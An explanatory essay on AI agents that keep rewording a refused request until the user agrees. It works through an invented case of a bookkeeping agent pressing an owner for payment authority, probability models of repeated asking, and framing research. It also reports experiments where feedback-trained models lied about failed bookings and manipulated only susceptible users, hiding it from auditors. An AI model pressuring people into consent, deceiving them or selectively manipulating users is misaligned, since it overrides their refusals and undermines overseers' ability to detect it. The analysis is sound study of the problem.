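# Repeated reframing by an AI until the user agrees, and when it becomes manipulation

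## What repeated reframing is, with an example

Repeated reframing happens when one party asks another to agree to something, is refused, and then keeps describing the same request in new words until the other agrees. People often do this to each other in shops, hospitals and families, and AI systems can now do it too. An AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, such as sending mail or paying bills) often needs its user's permission before it acts, and it can reword a request in seconds. Each description may be true and polite, and some may be useful to the user, but together they can still amount to pressure.

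### One request in five messages

The case that follows is an invention, and later sections return to it.

An AI agent keeps the books of a small firm. The firm receives about 600 invoices a year for up to 5,000 euros each, and the owner approves each one before the agent pays it. The agent asks her for standing authority, which she could withdraw at any time, to pay these invoices without asking her first. She declines and adds that approving them takes her hardly any time.

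The agent replies that it takes her about six minutes every working day, or 24 hours a year, and that the authority would save her this time. She writes back that this is more than she had thought, but that she likes to see money before it leaves. In its third message, the agent says that she approved 30 invoices after they were due last year, which cost the firm 1,200 euros in late fees, and that the authority would reduce such fees. She says no. In the fourth, the agent tells her that most firms of her size that use it have granted the same authority. She declines again. In the fifth, the agent suggests that she treat the arrangement as a trial that she can end at any time, and she agrees.

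Every statement in these messages was true, but the agent changed only its description of the request. The fifth message presented her right to end the arrangement as a reason to accept, though the arrangement had included that right from the start. If the agent had instead proposed a limit of 500 euros, or an authority that expired after a month, she would have had a new offer to consider.

The AI also never addressed her one stated reason for refusing, which was that she wanted to see the money before it left. Being able to end a trial would not let her get a payment back. Such concerns are common. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to AI agents, found through interviews and a survey that people weigh the scope and risk of what they permit, and care whether they can undo an action and work out afterwards what happened.

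### The terms

A framing is the choice of words, comparisons and emphasis used to describe an option. A framing effect is a change in a person's choice caused by the framing alone. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the idea, and their paper *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981) reported that preferences shift in predictable ways when the same problem is framed differently. The philosopher Eric Chwang's *Consent's Been Framed* (2015) gives the usual medical example, in which a patient accepts an operation with a 90% chance of survival but would have refused it if the doctor had described a 10% chance of death. The owner would be subject to a framing effect if she was unmoved by six minutes a day but agreed on hearing 24 hours a year, since these are the same amount of time over 240 working days.

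That pair of figures is an example of equivalence framing, which describes the same facts in logically equivalent ways. In *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, Brugman (2025) explains that the two descriptions may differ in whether they sound like a gain or a loss, or merely in scale, as with amounts per day and per year. The agent could have switched from loss to gain with the late invoices, because 30 late out of 600 is also 95% on time. Emphasis framing picks out some aspects of a matter and leaves others in the background. The late fees, the habits of other firms and the chance to stop are three real aspects of the authority, and the agent changed the emphasis by moving from one to the next. It never mentioned what happens when a false invoice for 4,900 euros arrives. Brugman also cautions that a speaker's choice between equivalent frames can itself convey information, as when a bookkeeper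 who says "24 hours a year" reveals which answer he hopes for.

When the agent tries one framing after another and stops at the one that gets agreement, it is conducting a search over framings.

Clarification is explanation meant to correct a misunderstanding, and it can succeed whatever the person then decides. The message about the 24 hours is the best candidate in the case. The owner had said something false about her working day, and the agent's correction succeeded because she took it in, even though she still said no.

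Persuasion aims at agreement, and ordinarily it offers reasons. The message about late fees is persuasion because the owner had made no mistake about the fees, and the agent mentioned them as a reason to agree. This isn't wrong in itself, since most people would want their bookkeeper to mention 1,200 euros in late fees.

Douglas Walton (2004), in *A new dialectical theory of explanation*, distinguishes explanation from argument by purpose. An explanation is meant to help the hearer understand something she already accepts as fact, while an argument is meant to get her to accept something she doubts. His example of an explanation is that cows can digest grass because they have a long digestive system with the right enzymes. Nobody doubts that cows digest grass, so the reason can only be there to help people understand it. Walton's test is whether the hearer already accepts the statement being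 explained or proved. He concedes that the test fails to settle many real passages, because the same words can do either job. "You spend 24 hours a year on this" explains something to an owner who has asked where her time goes, but it may be an argument for giving in if she has just refused.

Manipulation here means influence that is wrongful because of how it works on a person's decision. Philosophers usually distinguish it from coercion and rational persuasion, but they disagree about whether the wrong lies in bypassing a person's reason, tricking her or pressuring her. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, describes it without implying wrongdoing, as a means of getting people to do what they were not initially inclined to do. The owner's agreement fits that description, but so would agreement she gave for excellent reasons, and Noggle accordingly calls it both important and difficult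 to tell manipulation from persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with a man who has failed to persuade a woman with reasons and now has ten tactics to choose from, including making her feel guilty, warning her that her friends will scorn her, and nagging her endlessly. After the owner's second refusal, the agent is in roughly the same position. Its fourth message would have been plainly manipulative if it had hinted that other owners would think her backward, but it only reported what other firms do. It is much harder to say whether five messages of this kind can add up to manipulation when none of them contains such a hint.

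Valid consent is agreement that makes morally or legally permissible what would otherwise be impermissible. Chwang uses the term this way for medicine, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the conditions that bioethicists commonly attach to it: the person is capable of deciding, has the relevant information and decides voluntarily. If the agent pays a 4,000-euro invoice on Monday without asking, it spends the owner's money without permission. If she gives valid consent on Tuesday, the agent may make an identical payment on Wednesday. By the fifth message she has said yes, but it is disputed whether agreement reached through repeated reframing is valid consent.

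A refusal needs much less to count than consent does. In medical practice, a surgeon may not operate by force on a capable adult who has refused because of a simple factual mistake, even when there is no time to correct it. Likewise, the owner's first no bound the agent, even though it was based partly on a wrong idea of how long approvals take.

### Why the agent has a reason to explain again

If the agent explains the authority once, accepts whatever answer comes back, and never raises the matter again, the owner could grant the authority without realizing that it covers suppliers she has never dealt with. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) includes, among its questions for reviewers of such systems, whether the approval step lets a non-expert understand what authority they are lending. An agent cannot meet this standard by just displaying a text and waiting for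 a click. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on consent, a doctor who finds that a patient misunderstands a crucial risk should make some effort to explain it again, even if the first explanation was excellent and had worked with similar patients.

In teach-back, the explainer asks the other person to restate the matter in her own words, to find out whether another explanation is necessary. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which recommends the method to clinics, stresses that it tests how well the clinician explained, not the patient. "Do you understand?" does not count as a teach-back question, because patients tend to say yes whether they understand or not. Repeating the clinician's phrases is also weak evidence of understanding. If the patient gets something wrong, the clinician explains it again "using a different approach" and asks again,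 until the patient can describe it correctly. Walton (2011), in *A dialogue system specification for explanation*, includes the same step in his formal model, where the two parties shift into a dialogue of examination to test whether understanding has passed from one to the other.

As a teach-back question, the bookkeeping agent could ask the owner, "What would I do with an invoice for 4,000 euros from a supplier you have never used?" The right answer is that the agent would pay it without asking her. It could also ask, "What happens if you don't give me this authority?" The right answer is that invoices will keep waiting for her approval, and some will be paid late. The owner can answer both questions correctly and still refuse. AHRQ's model questions for informed consent also leave room for refusal, since they cover the downsides of the treatment, the alternatives, and what might happen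 if the patient chooses no treatment.

### How "she has not understood" becomes "she has not agreed"

The teach-back loop closely resembles a search over framings. In both, the explainer tries a description, looks at the response, and tries a different description if the response is not the right one. They differ in when the explainer stops. The clinician stops when the patient can restate the matter correctly. If the agent stops when the owner says yes, it is using the same procedure to get agreement rather than understanding, and someone who reads only one or two of its messages may not notice the difference.

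The change can happen even if the people who built the system meant no harm. Suppose they think the authority is obviously good for the owner, so that anyone who understood it would accept it. If she refuses, it follows that she hasn't understood, and the agent should explain it another way. The reasoning is valid, but its premise overlooks owners who understand the authority and still prefer to check each payment, and the woman in the case had told the agent she was one of them. The premise also makes an informed refusal impossible to recognize, because every refusal is treated as another sign that the explanation failed, and the explanations end only when she agrees.

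An agent can easily detect a yes, but it has to do some work to establish whether the owner understands. If it hasn't asked her a teach-back question, it has only her answer to go by, and it may treat that answer as a measure of her understanding.

In medicine, pursuing the two aims together often does little harm. AHRQ names better understanding and better adherence (patients doing what the clinician has advised) together as the first benefit of teach-back. That is reasonable for a patient who has already accepted an inhaler and needs to learn how to use it, because following the instructions depends mostly on understanding them. AHRQ also wants clinics to require teach-back when obtaining informed consent. There, understanding may not lead to adherence, because a patient can fully understand a proposed operation and not want it. The owner is in that patient's position, since she has not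 adopted a plan that the agent could help her carry out.

*DelegationBench* (2026) tests when AI agents should ask before they act. A model judges a proposed action and picks one of four verdicts: act, ask for authorization, request missing information, or refuse. Under its instructions, the model must not request information merely as a way of seeking permission. A similar distinction applies to the agent's owner, between what she does not know and what she has not authorized. The agent can explain what she does not know, but rewriting the explanation, however often, does not give it her permission.

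The case leaves two questions. The first is when the fifth message is wrong even though the second was not. Both messages are short and true, and both describe the same authority, so a reader who had only those two texts probably couldn't say which was worse. Any difference has to come from something outside the texts, such as what the owner had already said or what the agent was trying to achieve by writing again.

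The other question is what rule would have stopped the agent, and at which message. A stopping rule sets in advance when the system must stop explaining or asking. Under the rule "Never explain twice", the agent couldn't have told her about the 24 hours, which she turned out not to know about. Under "Explain until she understands", an agent that reads every refusal as a failure to understand could have sent all five messages and then a sixth.

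## How asking again in new words produces agreement

An agent that keeps asking until it hears yes can collect more agreement without improving its arguments at all. Suppose someone opposes a request, but any one framing of it has a small chance p of getting a yes from her anyway, perhaps because she is busy that day. She refuses a single framing with chance 1 − p. If each answer is independent of the others, she refuses n framings in a row with chance (1 − p)ⁿ, since independent chances multiply. In all other cases she has said yes at least once, and the chance of that is:

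1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a user has a 10% chance of agreeing each time the agent asks (p = 0.1), the chance that she has agreed at least once is 10% after one attempt, 19% after two, 27% after three and 34% after four. No framing works better than the others, and she is opposed throughout. The chance rises because the agent asks again after every no and stops at the first yes. If it also asked again after a yes, she would reverse her answer nine times in ten.

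The agent can also raise p, because each refusal may tell it something about the user. The owner of the small firm said that she likes to see money before it leaves, and a more skilful persuader than the bookkeeping agent would have tailored its next attempt to that preference. If tailoring raises p to 0.2, four attempts get at least one yes 59% of the time.

### Who says yes on each request

The formula applies only to users who oppose what the agent is offering. Others want it, or would want it if they had the facts right, so the value of asking again depends on how many of each group remain among those who refused.

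In an invented group of 1,000 users, 300 favour the request and say yes with probability 0.9 each time, because they are occasionally in a hurry and say no. Another 500 oppose it and say yes with probability 0.1 each time. The remaining 200 misunderstand the first request and say yes to it with probability 0.1. The agent corrects their error before the second request, and from then on they say yes with probability 0.9. If a user refuses, the agent asks again, up to four requests in all.

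On the first request, 270 of those in favour say yes, along with 50 opponents and 20 people who misunderstand. Of these 340 yeses, 290, or 85%, come from people who favour the request or would if they understood it. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies the size of each group by its chance of saying yes, then divides the yeses of interest by the total. The calculation is the same for later requests, but with fewer people left in each group. The fractions are averages.

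| Request | Yeses from people in favour | Yeses from people who misunderstood at first | Yeses from opponents | Share from people who favour it, or would if they understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 20 | 50 | 85% |
| 2 | 27 | 162 | 45 | 81% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 16.2 | 40.5 | 32% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 36.5 | 5% |

After the first request, 660 people have refused, and 210 of them would be glad to have the arrangement if they understood it and had a moment to think. A correction followed by a second request gets yeses from 189 of these people, but also from 45 opponents. That seems reasonable if the request is minor and easy to undo. After the second request, 426 people are left, and 405 of them (95%) are opponents. The agent has already corrected the only error, so most of the yeses to a third request come from people who don't want the arrangement, as do almost all of the yeses to a fourth.

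The owner had reached this point after the agent's second message, when she accepted its correction and still said no. With these invented numbers, someone who knew only that she had refused twice would estimate a 95% chance that she was opposed.

Over four requests the agent collects about 672 yeses, three quarters of them from people who want the arrangement or would if they understood it. A manager who saw only that total might be satisfied, even though the last request produced about 18 unwanted yeses for every wanted one.

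The agent could also avoid most of the downside of the second request. If it used a teach-back question to find the 180 people who still misunderstood, and asked only them again, it would get the same 162 yeses from them and none from opponents. It would miss the 27 people who had just been in a hurry, but they could come back on their own.

### When the assumptions fail

In practice, a person's answers to repeated requests aren't independent, because some people have made up their minds to refuse. Suppose half of the opponents never agree and the other half agree to each request with chance 0.2. The first request still gets 10% of opponents, but four requests now get 30% instead of 34%. The share of yeses from people who want the arrangement, or would if they understood it, is higher than with independent answers, at 37% on the third request and 7% on the fourth, but the conclusion hardly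 changes. It does change in the extreme case where a tenth of the opponents would agree to anything and the rest to nothing. Then every unwanted yes comes on the first request and later requests are merely annoying, because no opponent's answer varies from one request to the next.

Fatigue works in the other direction. If opponents get tired of refusing, so that their chance of saying yes goes from 0.1 to 0.15, 0.2 and 0.25, then 54% of them have agreed by the fourth request. The share from people who want the arrangement, or would if they understood, falls to 20% on the third request and 2% on the fourth. (Irritation could also lower the chance each time, and arithmetic can't settle which effect is stronger.)

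A third request is easiest to justify when the person has a second misunderstanding. Suppose half of the 200 people who misunderstand also have another error, which the agent corrects only before the third request. The share on that request is then 67% instead of 32%. The owner may have been one of these people. If she hadn't realized she could withdraw the authority at any time, the agent's talk of a trial corrected a real error. But the agent never checked, and it would have sent the same message to an owner who already knew. An agent should explain again only if there is some sign of an error beyond the refusal itself, such as a wrong answer to a teach-back question.

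### Optional stopping

Statisticians use the term "optional stopping" for collecting data until the result looks right. A clinical trial usually accepts a 5% risk of a false positive, so a useless treatment has a 5% chance of passing the test. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) recounts McPherson's explanation to doctors that this figure holds only for a single test. If researchers test the accumulating data ten times and can stop at any success, the risk rises to nearly 20%. The formula above would give 40% for ten independent tests, but the true figure is lower because each test reuses the data from earlier ones, much as someone who firmly refuses brings the same opinion to every request.

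Software companies have the same problem with A/B tests, which show different versions of a page or message to different users and compare the results. *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, a practitioner's guide, reports that testing for significance after every observation produces false positives 26.1% of the time instead of 5%. It also describes at least one testing framework with code that automatically ends an experiment once the result is significant. An AI that keeps rephrasing a question until the user says yes follows a similar rule.

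McPherson's remedy was to use a stricter threshold for each test (1.07% for ten tests) and to fix the number and timing of the tests in the trial's protocol. An agent could likewise adopt a stopping rule by fixing the number of requests in advance. It could also match the stricter threshold by requiring a clearer yes on the fifth request than on the first.

Some statisticians deny that optional stopping matters for Bayesian methods, which update a prior belief using all the data. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) argues that this depends on the prior, and that Bayesian methods can lose their protection with the default priors most researchers use in practice. The Bayesian argument still applies in part to repeated asking. A reader can weigh four refusals against one yes, whatever made the agent stop, but only if they see the whole exchange with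 the owner and not just a log entry marked "approved". The comparison is also limited because looking at trial data doesn't change the patients, whereas asking a person again may well change her.

Choosing when to stop can be persuasive even if everything else is honest. Urgun and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Best Garbling is No Garbling*, model a sender who controls both how clearly a listener sees a stream of evidence and when the stream ends. The listener updates correctly and agrees if her belief has reached a threshold by then. Under the conditions they set out, the sender can do no better than to show her all the evidence and choose when to stop. For example, if the listener starts at 30% and agrees at 60%, a patient sender who waits until her belief either reaches 60% or sinks towards zero can get a yes up to half the time. Half is the limit because a correct reasoner's expected belief after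 any evidence equals her starting belief.

### Why new words can work on old facts

*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) offers one account of where p might come from. The persuader adds no facts and only proposes an interpretation of facts the listener already has. This interpretation, which the paper calls a model, gives the probability of those facts in each possible state of the world. The listener compares the proposal with his own interpretation and adopts whichever makes the facts more probable, given what he believed beforehand.

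Schwartzstein and Sunderam's main example is an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor who assumes a constant chance of success, and who began with no idea what that chance was, predicts that the sixth company will succeed with probability 57%. A persuader tells him that things changed after the second failure and that only the last three companies count, which raises his prediction to 80%. The investor's original assumption is true in this example, but he switches to the persuader's false one because it gives the record of failures and successes a higher probability, 8.3% rather than 1.7%. The persuader could study the record before choosing when to say things changed, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that listeners don't take this into account.

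The bookkeeping agent has the same freedom. Suppose 24 of the 30 late approvals fell in the last three months, when about 150 invoices arrived. The agent could say the owner is losing control because about one invoice in six is now late, while she might think she has just had a bad quarter. It could also count over the last month or the last year and pick whichever period looked worst.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove a limit on how far a persuader can change a listener's belief by reinterpreting the facts. If the listener will consider any interpretation, his belief in a given state can rise at most to his prior belief divided by the probability that his own interpretation gave to the facts. In one of their cases, an investor thinks there is a 20% chance that a fund is good, and his own interpretation gave last year's high return a probability of 35%. No other interpretation of that return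 can raise his belief above 57%. If he had started at 10%, his own interpretation would have given the return a probability of 30%, and the limit would be 33%, below the 50% he needs to invest. People are therefore hard to persuade when their own explanation already fits what they have seen.

Two of their other results matter for an AI agent that talks to each user alone. A persuader can sometimes win over people with different beliefs by sending each a separate private message, even when no public message would persuade them all. When persuaders with opposite interests compete, they tend to push the listener back towards his original belief, but the owner heard only from the agent.

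Schwartzstein and Sunderam's *Online Appendix* also splits the effect of persuasion on the listener into two parts. The information component is what he gains by moving from his own interpretation to the true one. The framing component is the effect of moving from the true interpretation to the persuader's, and on average it can't be a gain, because he can't do better than act on the truth. This distinction is close to the one between clarification and pressure, but it is hard to use in practice because measuring either part requires knowing the true interpretation.

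The theory is also about beliefs, and the owner's wish to see the money before it left wasn't a belief. If she already knew that she could withdraw the authority, the word "trial" gave her no new view of the facts. She must have agreed for some other reason, perhaps because her attention shifted or she was worn down.

The theory also doesn't explain why a persuader would need several messages. In *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Azrieli and Das (2025) start from the known result that, with a listener who updates perfectly, a series of messages achieves nothing that a single one couldn't. They then consider a listener who moves only part of the way each time, as experiments have often found people do. Say she thinks there is a 20% chance that granting the authority will save her money, and she will grant it at 70%. Each message would take a perfect reasoner to 80%, but she goes only half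 the distance. She reaches 50% after one message, 65% after two and 72.5% after three, so she agrees after the third. This listener also never rules anything out completely, so the persuader can try again after a failed attempt.

### How hard it is to find the right words

Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, looks at how hard it is to find a persuasive message. The persuader can disclose any selection from a stock of true facts, and wants the listener's belief in some claim to pass a threshold. Twenty facts allow more than a million selections. The persuader can't judge the facts one at a time, because each may change what the others mean. Thirty late invoices are an argument for the authority, but a much weaker one if the owner also hears that the suppliers sent most of them with the wrong bank details.

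Wojtowicz claims the problem is NP-complete. Roughly, this means anyone can quickly check whether a proposed selection works, but nobody knows a quick method for finding one that works in every case. He thinks this helps explain why people accept arguments from others even when all the information is public, since they can see that an argument works even if they couldn't find it themselves.

Grastien (2025), in *Complexity Results of Persuasion*, points out an error in Wojtowicz's proof. The proof treats a collection of sets with no element common to all of them as if no two of the sets overlapped. The sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} have no element common to all three, yet each pair overlaps. The proof also sets the threshold at complete certainty, where the problem is easy because each further fact can only rule out more possibilities, so the persuader should disclose everything and see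 whether that is enough. Below certainty, an extra fact may rule out possibilities that favoured the claim. For the general case, Grastien gives a new proof that the problem is at least as hard as Wojtowicz had said.

This hardness gives users limited protection, because it concerns the worst case, and Wojtowicz concedes that cherry-picking is sometimes easy. The bookkeeping agent had about four considerations, which makes 16 possible selections, and a language model can write all of them out in moments. It doesn't need to predict which one will work, because the user's answer to each one shows whether it did.

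### Searching before the conversation starts

The agent in the invented case searched within one conversation, so anyone who reads all five messages can see what it did. A company can instead run the same search across users, sending different wordings to different people and keeping the one that gets the most yeses. Each user sees one polite message and answers once, so no single conversation shows the search. If the chosen wording raises p among opponents from 0.1 to 0.2, the first request gets a yes from 20% of them, slightly more than two ordinary requests would get.

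The count of yeses also can't show why a wording got more of them. In the group of 1,000 users above, a wording that cleared up the misunderstanding would raise the yeses on the first request from 340 to 500. A wording that left the misunderstanding in place but got 42% of opponents to agree would also produce 500. In the first case, 90% of the yeses come from people who want the arrangement or would if they understood it, compared with 58% in the second. To tell the two apart, the company would have to find out what users understood and wanted.

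The search can also happen in training, where developers adjust a model so that it produces more of whatever they reward. If they reward users' approval, the model may learn which words get approval before it interacts with any particular user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this by repeatedly training language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the lying stopped, but the model talked users out of the trip more often. One of its lines, "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?",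 is an ordinary question on its own.

The experiment used small models from 2024 and no real users, so it shows what rewarding approval can produce but not how often this happens in products. Williams and colleagues, however, cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators.

An auditor can't detect a message test or a training run from a single conversation, so they would need to see the test records and know what the developers rewarded. Reading more conversations helps only somewhat. In another experiment, a simulated therapy chat, Williams and colleagues made 2% of the users easy to manipulate. The model learned to recognize those users and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. At that rate, an auditor who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of missing those users entirely.

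## What framing and repeated asking do to people's answers

The calculations above used an invented value for p, the chance that someone who opposes a request says yes to one framing of it. Psychologists have measured how much wording changes people's answers and, less often, how much asking a second time does. Their experiments give a rough idea of realistic values for p, though few begin with someone refusing.

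### The disease problem

In *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice*, Tversky and Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the certain option. A separate group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the certain option.

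Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further gain or loss matters less to them than the one before. Saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so saving 200 for certain looks better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600. By the same logic, 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths looks better than 400 certain deaths.

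A swing of 50 percentage points is very large, but answers to this problem were unusually easy to influence through wording. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so neither is clearly better. Kühberger (2023) points out in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* that participants also weren't allowed to say they were indifferent. And they had no earlier answer to defend, unlike the owner of the small firm, who had already said no and given a reason.

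The effect does appear when money is at stake. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, one participant in ten played for real, and 42% preferred a 25% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $45. Other participants read about a two-stage game. They had a 25% chance of reaching the second stage, where they would get either $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45. The overall odds are the same, but 74% of this group preferred the $30, which sounded certain even though three in four players would never reach the second stage.

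According to Kühberger, his 2018 meta-analysis with Steiger (a pooling of results from many studies) found that the framing effect varied in size across versions of the disease problem with different subjects and designs, but did not disappear. The effect may be smaller outside that problem. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis of 146 experiments with 49,564 participants, found an average effect of half a standard deviation when different people read the different wordings, compared with about 1.2 standard deviations in the original disease result. It also found signs of publication bias, which tends to inflate such averages.

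Half a standard deviation could still matter a lot to someone seeking agreement. Suppose 10% of opponents would say yes to a plain request. If better wording moved everyone's inclination to agree by half a standard deviation, about 22% would say yes, close to the rise from 0.1 to 0.2 assumed earlier for tailored messages. This estimate is rough because judging whether an act is wrong isn't much like deciding whether to let a program pay your bills.

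### One person, two wordings

Each participant in the disease experiment saw only one version, so we can't know exactly how many people would have contradicted themselves. If one group had answered both versions without either answer influencing the other, between 50% and 72% of them would have moved from the certain programme to the gamble. Kühberger writes that about three quarters of the participants showed the effect and the rest did not, but the 72% who chose the certain programme include anyone who would have chosen it under any description.

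People who can see both descriptions together may behave differently. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens, but only 3% chose it. When 86 other people saw the combined outcomes, all of them chose the better pair.

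This suggests that a framing can stop influencing people once the comparison is easy, though it wasn't a test of two wordings of one option. An agent that searches over framings also shows the user many descriptions, but one at a time, each after the last has failed. If the bookkeeping agent had put "six minutes a day", "24 hours a year", "30 late" and "95% on time" in a single message, the owner could have more easily noticed which of them described the same fact.

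### Which changes of wording matter

The agent could also have described the savings as losses, changing "The authority would save you late fees" to "Without the authority, you will go on losing money to late fees". Psychologists call this goal framing, which means describing either the benefit of acting or the loss from not acting. According to Kühberger, meta-analyses find that its effects are very small and mostly insignificant, so an agent that relied on it alone would probably achieve little.

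Relabelling a single property, such as calling beef 80% lean instead of 20% fat, seems to work more reliably, though Kühberger knows of no meta-analysis that gives the average effect. He cites recent work by Poor and Isaac in which the effect shrank or vanished once people had consumed the product. The owner has approved invoices herself for some time, so a new label may sway her less than it would someone who has just bought the firm.

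These are all equivalence framings, but repeated reframing usually relies on emphasis, which is also the subject of most framing research. Kühberger cites a count by Borah of 380 framing papers from 1997 to 2007, of which about 60% studied emphasis framing and about 20% equivalence framing. An emphasis effect is harder to interpret. If a person chooses differently after hearing "90% survive" than after "10% die", the wording probably caused the difference. But if the owner changes her mind after hearing about late fees, she may simply have remembered a cost she had neglected.

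The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further, arguing that it can be rational to value an act differently under two descriptions even when you know they describe the same act. His example, as Kühberger retells it, is Agamemnon, who can see killing his daughter as obedience to a goddess or as murder. Each description gives him different reasons to consider. Kühberger doubts that this defence applies to a project described as having either a 70% chance of success or a 30% chance of failure, and that seems right. But Bermúdez's argument means that a large emphasis effect isn't, on its own, evidence that anyone has been misled.

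### Asking "why not?"

In a 2009 study, Franklin Boster and colleagues examined a method they named "dump-and-chase", in which the asker doesn't accept a refusal. If the person refuses without giving a reason, the asker replies "why not?" to draw one out. He then argues that the reason isn't a real problem, and may repeat the request many times. Dolinski (2016) describes and criticises the study in *Techniques of Social Influence*.

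In the first experiment, researchers asked passers-by to watch a bicycle for ten minutes. With dump-and-chase, 60% agreed. Only 20% agreed with the door-in-the-face technique, in which the asker makes a larger request (here 20 minutes), expects a refusal, and then retreats to the smaller one. A third group heard a reason with almost no content, "because I cannot watch it", and 45% of them agreed, according to PsyBlog's *Don't Take No For An Answer*, which puts the whole sample at 60 people.

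The 60% looks less impressive because 40% of the dump-and-chase group, as Dolinski points out, had agreed to the plain request before anyone asked them why not. If the three groups were equal in size, eight of 20 people agreed at once, and four of the 12 who refused changed their minds. That is a third, but with such a small sample the true share could plausibly be anything from 10% to 65%. Dolinski also suspects that door-in-the-face did badly for a reason specific to the bicycle request, since a stranger who first asked for 20 minutes might not come back after ten.

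Comparing 60% to 40% is also a problem because the experimenters pressed only the people who had refused, so the total could rise but not fall. To learn what asking "why not?" adds, they would have needed a group in which the asker just repeated the request.

The second experiment asked people to volunteer to hand out brochures for a theatre group. PsyBlog reports agreement of 50% with dump-and-chase, 36% with door-in-the-face, 26% when a small request came first, and 13% with an empty reason. The four groups had 67 participants in total, so the difference between the top two results was two or three people. According to Dolinski, dump-and-chase reliably beat only the empty reason.

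Even if the method works, these experiments can't show why. Dolinski suggests that persistence may make the request look important, so that refusing it causes sympathy or guilt. Or perhaps a person who gives a reason for refusing has implied that she would otherwise agree, and feels bound to agree once the asker has dealt with that reason. Or perhaps people become more agreeable whenever they are drawn into a conversation. Only the second explanation requires the asker to say anything relevant, and a bad answer might work nearly as well as a good one. In the bicycle experiment, the difference between arguing with people's reasons and giving them an empty reason was too small to rule out chance.

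By this standard the bookkeeping agent was a poor persuader, since it never answered the reason the owner had given.

### A second request now, or in two days

An experiment by Dolinski himself comes closer to separating the effect of reasons from the effect of pressure, because he varied the time between two requests. He chose two about equally demanding favours for a blind student: filling in a survey for the student's thesis and recording five pages of a textbook. Four hundred students in dormitories heard both requests, in either order, and 49% agreed to the first.

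Among people who refused the first request, 59 of 102 (58%) agreed to the second when they heard it immediately, compared with 40 of 103 (39%) when they heard it two or three days later. If the delay made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred.

The immediate request therefore succeeded more often among people who had just said no than the first request had among everyone. Some of them may have preferred the second favour, but that was equally true of the people asked after a delay. The delay was the only difference between the two groups, and it reduced the number who agreed by about a third. Those extra agreements seem to have depended on the moment, perhaps on the awkwardness of refusing the same person twice.

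Dolinski explains the timing with a theory by Tybout, Sternthal and Calder. After refusing, a person may think about her own behaviour ("I said no before"), which makes another no more likely, or about the asker's behaviour, which makes a yes more likely if he seems to have lowered his demands. The concession is most noticeable when it comes right after the refusal. The bookkeeping agent's fifth message may have looked like such a concession because it used the word "trial".

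However, the two favours were different, so the second request was not a rewording of the first. Dolinski cites an older finding by Robert Cialdini and colleagues that making a first request doesn't make people more likely to agree to a second if the two are obviously similar in content and difficulty. Rewording may therefore matter partly because it makes an old request look new.

### Parents who resisted vaccines

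Doctors also persist when they meet resistance. Opel, Heritage and Taylor (2013), in *The Architecture of Provider-Parent Vaccine Discussions at Health Supervision Visits*, filmed 111 children's check-ups with 16 clinicians in the Seattle area. In 38 of them, the parent resisted after the clinician brought up vaccines. The clinician stood by the original recommendation in 19 of those 38 visits, and nine of the 19 parents (47%) then accepted it. Three of the 11 parents whom a questionnaire had identified as hesitant about vaccines accepted, as did six of the other eight.

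*The Influence of Provider Communication Behaviors on Parental Vaccine Acceptance* (Opel, Mangione-Smith and colleagues, 2015) is a later paper on the same visits. By the end of the visit, 13 of the 19 parents whom clinicians had pressed had accepted every recommended vaccine, compared with one of the 19 whom clinicians had not pressed.

The findings depend heavily on what counted as resistance. It included plain refusals, such as "I don't want him vaccinated today", and indirect replies, such as "I don't know", "We're flying tomorrow" and a question about where a child would catch hepatitis B. A parent who asks a question hasn't refused anything, and a doctor who answers it may only be clarifying. According to the 2015 paper, all 14 parents who resisted and later accepted everything had resisted indirectly. If that is correct, no parent who had plainly refused went on to accept everything.

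This doesn't fit the 2013 paper, in which clinicians pressed on after 80% of explicit refusals (about 16 parents) but only 17% of indirect ones (about three). The 13 parents who accepted after being pressed can't all have been among the three who refused indirectly. One of the papers may have swapped its labels, but we can't tell which from the published numbers. So the study shows either that persistence worked only on parents who had questions and doubts, or that it worked on parents who had said no outright. These are very different findings for the purposes of this report.

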